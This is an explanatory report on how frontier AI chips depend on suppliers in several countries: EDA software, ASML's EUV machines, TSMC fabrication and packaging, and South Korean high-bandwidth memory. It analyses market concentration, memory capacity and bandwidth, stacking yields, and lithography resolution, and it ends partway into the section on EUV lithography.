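# Frontier AI's Dependence on Memory, Chipmaking Tools and Design Software from Several Countries

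## What goes into a frontier AI chip, and who supplies it?

Frontier AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run the largest artificial intelligence models. Engineers also call them accelerators because they speed up the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up most of a model's computation. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

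US companies design most frontier AI chips, own the largest cloud services that rent them out, and train the most capable models on them, but they make little of the hardware. South Korea supplies most of the memory, the Netherlands supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, a Taiwanese company does most of the manufacturing, and Japanese firms supply much of the material. Since 2022 the US government has used this division of labour against China by restricting sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The same division of labour could hurt the United States if one of its own suppliers stopped delivering.

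### From specification to data centre

Production of Nvidia's current accelerator, the Rubin GPU, involves all of these countries, starting with a specification written in Santa Clara, California. Nvidia describes a processor with 336 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that make up every chip, on two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Up to 288 gigabytes of memory sit beside the dies and can supply them with up to 22 terabytes of data per second.

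Because 336 billion transistors are too many to place by hand, engineers describe what the circuit should do in a specialised programming language, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a layout that a factory can make. The dominant EDA suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to the German group Siemens.

Nvidia then sends the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Rubin with N3P, a version of its 3-nanometre generation, or process node, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that yields many dies. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit on it layer by layer, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV)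 light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each Rubin die fills the largest area that a machine can expose in one go, as WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* notes, so a bigger processor has to be split across two dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is supplied separately from the logic dies. It consists of vertically stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and is made by three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A Rubin GPU uses eight 36-gigabyte stacks of the current generation, HBM4. TSMC joins the stacks and the two logic dies on a finely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

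Contract manufacturers, including Taiwan's Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, assemble the packaged chips into servers. Rubin's main form is a rack the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 GPUs, with 576 stacks of HBM between them, and 36 general-purpose processors. On 1 December 2026, Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said shipments exceeded 1,000 racks a month. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, converts that into 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of memory a month, if all the racks are of this type.

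| Step | Leading firms | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Design software (EDA) | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Germany (Siemens) |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Japan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States (Micron) |
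| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron | Taiwan |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |

Customers who switch from Nvidia to chips designed by AMD, Google or Amazon still depend on the same supply chain. *AI Chip Components*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks what these four largest designers consume, and all four use logic wafers from TSMC, CoWoS packaging and HBM. The overlap continues at the last step, where Taiwan's server makers also build machines around Google's and Amazon's own chips, as Lee (2026) describes in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*.

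Memory is added after the logic wafer is made, so a late delivery of HBM delays chips whose silicon has already been paid for. Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses its logic wafer about twelve weeks before sale, and its packaging and memory about eight weeks before. On that assumption, at the end of September 2025 Nvidia held partly built chips of its previous generation, Blackwell, that had used wafers but had no memory yet.

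### Where the United States leads

The US lead in design is easiest to see in spending and revenue figures. Epoch AI estimates that all four designers together spent roughly $53 billion in 2025 on the components of their AI chips, including fabrication, packaging, memory and assembly. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and whole systems. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the designer keeps far more of the value than the firms that make the chips and their components.

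Three US companies hold 63% of the world cloud services market. The US also leads in models, though more in capability than in number. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Epoch AI counted for 2025, and American ones released 68. The US position weakens quickly further back in the supply chain. The US is strong in design software and holds about a fifth of the HBM market through Micron, but it has no maker of EUV machines and depends on TSMC for nearly all of the newest logic dies and their packaging.

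### What "control" can mean

People who say that a country controls part of this chain may have any of four things in mind, and these often come apart.

A firm's owners collect its profits and appoint its managers, but the location of the factories determines which earthquakes, power cuts or blockades can stop production. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and in its February 2026 annual report it describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia, with expansion under way in the United States and Latin America.

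Legal jurisdiction, the power to order a firm to sell or not to sell, can reach far beyond a country's own factories. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. A later licence allows Nvidia to sell small numbers of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers. Although these chips are made in Asia, Nvidia must first bring each one to the United States for inspection, and the chip incurs a 25% US tariff on entry. The sales also depend on Chinese law, and when Nvidia filed its report, it did not yet know whether Beijing would admit the chips.

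Replacing a supplier takes engineering work and time. In its report, Nvidia names two foundries, TSMC and Samsung, and three sellers of memory, but for packaging it names only the CoWoS technology. Even where several suppliers exist, a buyer cannot switch quickly, because each new part has to pass the buyer's tests. SK Hynix had problems with the data signals of its HBM4, and its volume production slipped to the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce, as cited in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Building new factories elsewhere takes even longer. Nvidia warns that its expansion depends on whether its partners in each region can reach the necessary volume in time.

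Governments and companies usually want to control supply, either by securing an input for themselves or by denying it to others. Being able to do one does not necessarily mean being able to do the other. The H20 case is good evidence that Washington can deny chips to China, but it does not show that Washington could keep a factory in Taiwan running. Companies try to secure supply by contract. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, which reserve capacity through 2028. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) adds that owners of large cloud platforms can reserve scarce processors in the same way, and that smaller developers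 then depend on those owners.

### How concentrated is each step?

The economist Piyush Akimitsu has put the whole chain on one scale. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities apply to mergers. To compute it, one squares each supplier's share of the market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

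The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' market shares. With shares in per cent, its maximum is 10,000. For HBM, Akimitsu uses figures from Counterpoint Research, which LaPedus reports for the third quarter of 2025 in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*: SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The index is therefore 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, and SK Hynix alone accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 2.4, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

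| Step | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

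US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score exceeds 1,800. Every hardware step in the table is above that threshold, while models and cloud services, which regulators watch most closely, are below it. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so his scores tend to be too low. The packaging score of 8,100 is TSMC's 90% share squared.

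Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law cannot reach the concentrated layers of the supply chain because they are under foreign or state control. This holds for packaging and lithography but not for accelerators. He reports that one firm supplies about 86% of the accelerator market but gives no concentration index for it. By his method, the index would be at least 86², or 7,396. That firm is Nvidia, an American company, so US law can easily reach one of the most concentrated layers in the chain.

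The result also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. Akimitsu finds that the index for developers of frontier models is near 500 by firm but above 5,000 by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. For HBM, counting by country combines SK Hynix and Samsung into a South Korean share of 79% and raises the index from 4,174 to 6,682. The firm-level index is relevant to a buyer who fears a price cartel, while the country-level index is relevant to anyone worried about a war on the Korean peninsula.

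### Price or absence

A supplier with few competitors can raise its price or fail to deliver, and Akimitsu argues that for many inputs only failure to deliver is a serious danger. Suppose each unit of a product costs C to make and needs a quantity x of some input at price p. The input's share of the cost is then θ = px/C, and a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. An input that makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost could become ten times as expensive and add only 0.9% to the total, but the chip cannot be made without it.

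His main example is gallium. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply of the metal and has already restricted its export. The argument works well for gallium because it is a negligible part of a chip's cost. He then extends the argument to the whole chain, with a partial exception for electricity. That seems too broad, because memory is a substantial cost for anyone who builds AI servers, and its price has soared. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments counted in bits grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

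Even so, buyers have behaved much as Akimitsu would expect. Counterpoint's analyst Jeongku Choi observes that customers now compete to secure supply and haggle less over price. Before a shortage stops production, a chipmaker can also redesign the chip to use less of the scarce part, an option the formula leaves out because it assumes fixed inputs. Li (2026) reports in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that Nvidia has tested versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with much less memory.

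### What the index leaves out

Any such index depends on how one defines the market. Akimitsu defines it by single steps that a chipmaker cannot avoid, which is reasonable from the buyer's side because ordinary DRAM cannot replace HBM. The boundary is less clear from the seller's side. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM when its HBM4 ran late. If the market includes all DRAM, Counterpoint's shares for the third quarter of 2026 (Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, the Chinese firm CXMT 9%) give an index of only about 2,800.

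The scores also go out of date, and they don't show when the leading supplier changes. By the second quarter of 2026 the HBM shares had moved to 50%, 33% and 18%, according to rounded figures in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Those shares put the index near 3,900. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the following quarter. If the two firms swapped shares, the index would stay the same, though the change would matter to a customer tied to one of them. Other entries are older than they look. Akimitsu's figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication, for example, goes back to a 2021 report.

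Market shares don't show whether a product is scarce. A monopolist with idle machines scores 10,000, the top of Akimitsu's scale, while three rivals with full order books score far less, even though their customers are the ones who have to wait. Epoch AI lists logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks in AI chip production since 2023. The list includes HBM but not EUV machines, although EUV machines have the top score and HBM scores less than half as much.

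## Why does AI need high-bandwidth memory, and why do only three firms make it?

HBM is a bottleneck because a large model needs memory that is both big enough to hold it (capacity) and able to deliver its numbers to the logic dies quickly enough to keep them busy (bandwidth), and the two are hard to combine. Ordinary DRAM offers cheap capacity but far too little bandwidth, while memory built into the logic die is extremely fast but tiny. HBM is a compromise between them, and *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that all the leading accelerators use it.

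### Capacity

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most are weights, which the model multiplies by its inputs. A chip that trains a model has to store much more than the weights. It also holds activations (the intermediate results of each layer), gradients (which show how each weight should change) and statistics kept by the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. The most common optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

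Developers usually train in mixed precision, which means that the chip does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps 32-bit copies where rounding errors would build up. Each parameter then takes up:

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy of the weight) + 4 (average gradient) + 4 (average squared gradient) = 16 bytes

A trillion parameters therefore need 16 terabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 56 GPUs, not counting activations. It would have needed 200 of Nvidia's 2022 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each.

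Using a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes less memory than training because there are no gradients or optimiser statistics to store. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on four Rubin GPUs. But each user's session also needs memory. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chip keeps intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid calculating them again. The cache grows with the length of the session and can rival the model in size, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). When caches fill the memory, an operator has to serve fewer users on each chip, which raises the cost per user.

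### Bandwidth

Dividing a chip's arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy. Nvidia now lists Rubin at 4 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) for 16-bit numbers and 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, down from the 22 in an earlier specification:

4 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (19.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 208 operations per byte

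The chip calculates faster with 8-bit numbers, so the requirement rises to about 911 operations per byte. With 4-bit numbers it is about 1,823. Any task that performs fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

Generating text falls far below these thresholds. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into prefill, in which the chip processes all the user's input tokens together, and decode, in which it produces the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the weights for each. When decoding for a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token. A 16-bit weight fills two bytes, so decode performs about one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.5% of the time.

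Operators narrow the gap by batching, or reading each weight once and using it for many users. With 16-bit weights, Rubin's arithmetic and memory bandwidth are in balance at about 208 simultaneous users. With 8-bit or 4-bit weights, it takes about 456, because the chip also does arithmetic faster at lower precision. Batching doesn't reduce reads of the KV cache, since every user has a different one. It also works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. If a model uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, the average expert handles one token in 32, so the batch has to be 32 times as large to get the same use out of each weight.

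In prefill and most of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, the chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once, so the limit is usually arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. The optimiser's update during training is an exception, moving more than 16 bytes per parameter for roughly a dozen operations, but it runs only once per batch. Reinforcement learning matters more. In this later stage of training, the model generates answers and learns from their scores, so the chips spend much of their time on decode. Patel and colleagues argue that this is making training more like inference and more dependent on memory bandwidth.

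Bandwidth also limits how fast each user gets an answer. A Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If it had to do that for every token, it could produce at most 67 tokens a second for each user, regardless of batch size. Ma and Patterson give a bandwidth of 51 gigabytes a second for one module of DDR5, the ordinary server memory, so matching the GPU's bandwidth would take about 375 modules.

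The imbalance has been growing for years. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Chip designers have responded by buying more and faster HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM is fast because it sends data over many connections at once. A DDR5 module uses 64 connections, while an HBM4 stack uses 2,048. In Rubin each connection carries 9.375 gigabits a second, which adds up to 2.4 terabytes a second per stack and 19.2 for the eight stacks. A circuit board cannot carry so many wires so close together, so the memory has to sit next to the logic die on the finely wired base that advanced packaging provides. Usually only two edges of the processor are free for memory, because the other two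 carry its links to the outside, so manufacturers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

Manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory start with DRAM wafers made on much the same production lines as ordinary memory. They etch narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with metal to form through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that carry power and data up the stack. They then attach the wafer to a temporary carrier and grind down its back until the vias are exposed. The dies also have to be thin so that the finished stack is level with the processor beside it, but thinner dies warp and break more easily. The standards body JEDEC limited the stack's height to 720 micrometres for earlier generations and later raised the limit to 775 to allow taller stacks.

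After thinning, the manufacturer adds tiny solder bumps to both sides of the wafer, tests the dies and cuts them apart. It then stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the DRAM and the processor. SK Hynix melts all the solder joints in the stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound that it developed with the materials firm Namics. Samsung and Micron place a film between the dies and press and heat the layers one at a time. Patel and colleagues consider SK Hynix's method faster and better at removing heat, which matters because DRAM tolerates heat poorly.

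The manufacturer tests each finished stack before shipping it, but the tests don't catch every fault. A faulty stack is expensive once TSMC has joined it to a processor, because the whole package may be lost. According to data from large cloud companies, HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failures.

The machines that bond the dies in this process must align them to within a few micrometres or better, and in 2025 the South Korean firm Hanmi had a near monopoly on these machines for HBM. In April of that year, after SK Hynix ordered bonders from Hanmi's rival Hanwha, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. The Hanwha machines had not arrived, and bonders from a third maker, ASMPT, did not work for SK Hynix's 12-layer product. According to Patel and colleagues, if the engineers had stayed away, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within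 weeks or months. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

### Yield and wafer area

Each added layer makes a stack more likely to fail. If each bond succeeds with probability y, a stack of n dies on a base die works with probability yⁿ. At 99% per bond, 92% of 8-layer stacks work and 89% of 12-layer stacks do. (Patel and colleagues use the same example but give 87% for 12 layers.) One bad bond can waste all the good dies in the stack, so at an 89% yield a manufacturer uses 13.5 dies for every 12 it sells. Small differences in skill have large effects on yield. At 97% per bond, only 69% of 12-layer stacks work.

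The formula overestimates the yield of tall stacks because it treats the bonds as independent, when slight tilts that are harmless in one layer can add up to a defect over twelve. It also leaves out losses before stacking, which Patel and colleagues think are the bigger problem, largely because it is hard to deliver enough power through the vias.

HBM also needs more silicon per bit. The vias take up space on every die, and SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4, so each bit takes 1.85 times the area before any losses. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the next generation, used about three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, and that it expected a higher ratio for HBM4. The two comparisons involve different products, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If area accounts for a factor of 1.85, poorer yield and other overheads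 account for about 1.6, which would mean that HBM yields around 60% as well as ordinary DRAM.

HBM4 should widen the gap because it doubles the number of data connections, which take up more of the die. Newer DRAM processes have the opposite effect because they pack more bits into the same area. The same production lines make both HBM and ordinary memory (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*), so every wafer used for HBM removes a larger amount of ordinary memory from the market.

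Layer count is one of the few things a buyer can change quickly. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, that Nvidia has asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4 because of heat, packaging yield and tight supply. The two firms aim to ship it in volume from the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*. A shorter stack has the same number of data connections, so the change reduces capacity but not bandwidth. Eight stacks of eight 3-gigabyte dies hold 192 gigabytes, the same as the smallest Rubin Ultra sample described by 권 (2026) in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. Nvidia had planned up to a terabyte for that chip. With 192 gigabytes per GPU, the trillion-parameter training run would need 84 GPUs, compared with 56 for Rubin.

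### Why there are only three suppliers

A company has to be good at making DRAM before it can make competitive HBM, and few companies are. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 87% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). China's CXMT had 10% and Taiwan's Nanya had 2%. CXMT is working on HBM but faces export controls. Nanya is less than a tenth the size of Micron in the DRAM market.

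For a long time, the returns from DRAM gave outsiders little reason to enter the market. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three leaders will generate roughly $300 billion in free cash flow (what remains after investment) from DRAM in 2026. That is about 65% more than in the previous decade combined, which implies a total near $180 billion for that decade. To win a share of that, an entrant would have had to build factories and gain years of experience. The prospects are much better now, but the incumbents have the money to expand first, and SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years.

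An established DRAM manufacturer can move into HBM, but it is hard. Micron skipped the standard version of HBM3 and entered with HBM3E, after concentrating on its vias and power delivery. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, struggled more, partly because a supplier also has to satisfy Nvidia, the largest buyer.

Nvidia tests each new HBM product with its own processors before accepting volume shipments, a process called qualification. Samsung spent much of 2024 and 2025 trying to qualify its HBM3E. Its share of the HBM market fell from 40% in the third quarter of 2024 to 22% a year later, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Wccftech, and had been as low as 15% in the second quarter of 2025. Failed tests may not explain the whole decline, because Samsung's yields were also worse than its rivals'. Samsung had the factories and the money throughout, but it still needed approval from the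 main customer.

| HBM revenue share | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

With HBM4, SK Hynix was the supplier that had problems. Samsung had taken a risk by using a newer generation of DRAM than its competitors, as 박 (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, and had to raise the yield of an unfamiliar process. It still began commercial shipments in February 2026 and was the first to complete validation, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). SK Hynix began volume shipments to Nvidia at the end of June, as Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*. A buyer with three approved suppliers can shift orders when one has problems, but in both cases the supplier took months or longer to recover.

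Nvidia makes qualification harder by asking for more than the industry standard. JEDEC specifies 8 gigabits a second per connection for HBM4. Nvidia asked for 10, partly to stay ahead of a competing AMD chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*. Its later target of 22 terabytes a second required about 10.75 gigabits a second per connection. The final specification is 9.375, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). Because Rubin's arithmetic rate stayed the same, the cut raised the 16-bit break-even point from about 182 operations per byte to 208. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* attributes the lower target to suppliers' difficulty in reaching the speed. If that is right, Nvidia had to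 fit its flagship product to what the memory makers could deliver, despite its buying power.

### Base dies from Taiwan

Until HBM4, memory companies generally made the base die themselves with DRAM technology. HBM4's faster interface calls for a more advanced logic process, and SK Hynix turned to TSMC under a partnership the two firms announced in April 2024. Micron kept the HBM4 base die in-house but has chosen TSMC for the next generation, HBM4E. Samsung makes its base dies at its own foundry on a 4-nanometre process.

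SK Hynix's HBM4 is therefore a South Korean product with a Taiwanese base die in every stack. In normal times this adds little risk, since most finished stacks go to TSMC for packaging anyway. It would matter if Nvidia wanted to package chips outside Taiwan during an interruption there, because SK Hynix could make new HBM4 only until it ran out of base dies, while Samsung could continue production. The exposure is growing as HBM4 replaces HBM3E, which still accounted for most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

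The new base dies also make it harder to change suppliers. Chip designers can have them customised for a particular accelerator, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that memory makers are becoming design partners rather than sellers of a standard commodity. 권 reports that Nvidia and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, have agreed on a $500 billion partnership that includes joint development of HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations. Such an agreement gives Nvidia a stronger claim on SK Hynix's output, but a stack designed for Nvidia's chips is of little use to other customers, and Nvidia cannot easily buy an equivalent from Samsung.

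### Memory as a share of cost

Memory is now the largest component cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, across chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Logic dies stayed at 13–14%, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Annual spending on components grew by roughly $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

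Epoch AI estimates these figures from company accounts, suppliers' filings and analysts' reports, since contract prices are secret. If only the estimate for memory is off, the plausible ranges for its share of the cost are 48–56% in early 2024 and 60–67% in late 2025, which still shows a rise. If the estimates for every component are off in the least favourable direction at once, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. That combination of errors is unlikely, and even then memory would make up more than half the cost in late 2025.

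Under Akimitsu's cost-share formula with θ = 0.63, doubling the HBM price raises the cost of the components by 63%, provided the designer uses the same amount of memory. The chip's selling price rises by a smaller percentage because the designer's margin is so large. If components make up a quarter of the selling price, the doubling adds about 16% to it, or less if the designer absorbs some of the increase. A memory maker can therefore hurt its customers by raising prices, even if it keeps delivering.

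TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027 after a pause in 2026. The wafer area that HBM requires is one reason to believe the forecast. TechInsights finds that HBM sells at close to the same price as conventional DRAM. If a bit of HBM uses three times as much wafer area, manufacturers currently earn more from a wafer of conventional DRAM, and they have little reason to keep expanding HBM output unless its price rises.

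### What the substitutes give up

Other kinds of memory can do some of HBM's work. The table compares them by capacity, bandwidth and the time it takes to read the whole memory once. That read time is the minimum time per token if the chip has to read everything it stores for each token.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 (one Rubin GPU) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |
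| SRAM (one Groq 3 chip) | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| GDDR7 (one Rubin CPX) | 128 GB | 2 TB/s | 64 ms |
| LPDDR5X (one Vera processor) | 1,500 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 1,250 ms |
| High-bandwidth flash (one stack, projected) | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 313 ms |

SRAM is fast memory built into the logic die itself. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, according to Wccftech. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 of these chips, compared with four Rubin GPUs. The start-ups Groq and Cerebras both began with SRAM-only designs, and Ma and Patterson observe that both later had to add external DRAM as models outgrew their chips. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin, for customers who will pay for very fast answers. SRAM also takes up space on logic wafers, so a buyer who switched to it would need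 less memory from South Korea and more wafers from a foundry.

GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards, costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Nvidia announced a chip that uses it, Rubin CPX, for prefill, which is limited mainly by arithmetic. SemiAnalysis puts the chip's bandwidth at 2 terabytes a second, about a tenth of the ordinary Rubin's, so it is poorly suited to decode. Nvidia now lists five types of rack for the Rubin platform, which include the Groq chips but not Rubin CPX.

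LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, serves as a second tier of memory. Each of Nvidia's Vera processors has up to 1.5 terabytes of it, and an operator can move KV caches there while a user is inactive. The caches must move back to HBM before the GPU can use them at full speed. LPDDR and GDDR do little to reduce dependence on the three memory firms, because both are DRAM and the same firms dominate their production.

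High-bandwidth flash would be a bigger change. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix is helping to develop it. It stacks flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM, and could hold about ten times as much. But flash wears out as data are rewritten, and a read takes microseconds, compared with tens of nanoseconds for DRAM. Ma and Patterson therefore suggest using it to store weights during inference, when they don't change, and conclude that it cannot replace all HBM. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, modelled systems that used flash as a main GPU memory for both reading and writing. They found that these systems could serve larger batches with fewer GPUs, but only if the flash read about as fast as HBM and lasted much longer than it does today. Flash looks unsuitable for training, which rewrites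 every weight at each step.

Compression reduces the need for memory. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the space but can reduce accuracy, and developers can shrink the KV cache in similar ways. In training, they can also discard activations and recalculate them later, which takes extra computation. These methods save money, but they haven't reduced demand for HBM so far. Patel and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers use each gain in memory for larger models and longer contexts, stop economizing, and then have to rediscover how to save memory when it is full again.

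## Why does only one company make EUV lithography machines?

ASML's monopoly is fairly recent. In the 1990s Nikon and Canon of Japan led the market for lithography machines, and ASML, a smaller firm that grew out of the Dutch electronics group Philips, was catching up. All three expected chipmakers to eventually need light of a much shorter wavelength and worked on the technology, but only ASML built a machine that factories could use. This took roughly two decades and relied on research from US national laboratories, German mirrors and lasers, and a good deal of money from ASML's customers.

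### How fine a line light can print

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics then project a reduced image of the mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Engineers describe the fineness of the result by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines. For a single exposure, the Rayleigh criterion gives the limit:

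smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the angle of the illumination. Its physical minimum is 0.25, and 0.3 is a demanding but realistic value for a factory. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33. The limits are therefore:

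DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

The DUV figure depends on immersion, a technique that ASML developed in 2003, in which the light passes through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water, the aperture cannot exceed 1. EUV machines have only a quarter of the aperture, but the wavelength is 14 times shorter, so the lines come out 3.5 times finer. ASML's newest type, High NA, raises the aperture to 0.55 and lowers the limit to about 7 nanometres. (The "3-nanometre" in the name of Rubin's process is a label for a generation and does not measure any line on the chip.)

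### Several passes for one layer

Before EUV, chipmakers got past the 43-nanometre limit by multi-patterning, which builds up one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies fresh resist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps.

Another version starts from a single exposure. The factory prints ridges of a temporary material, coats them with a thin film, etches the film off the horizontal surfaces and then removes the ridges. The film on the two sides of each ridge remains, so each ridge produces two lines. Doing this once reduces the half-pitch from 43 to about 21 nanometres, and doing it twice reduces it to about 11.

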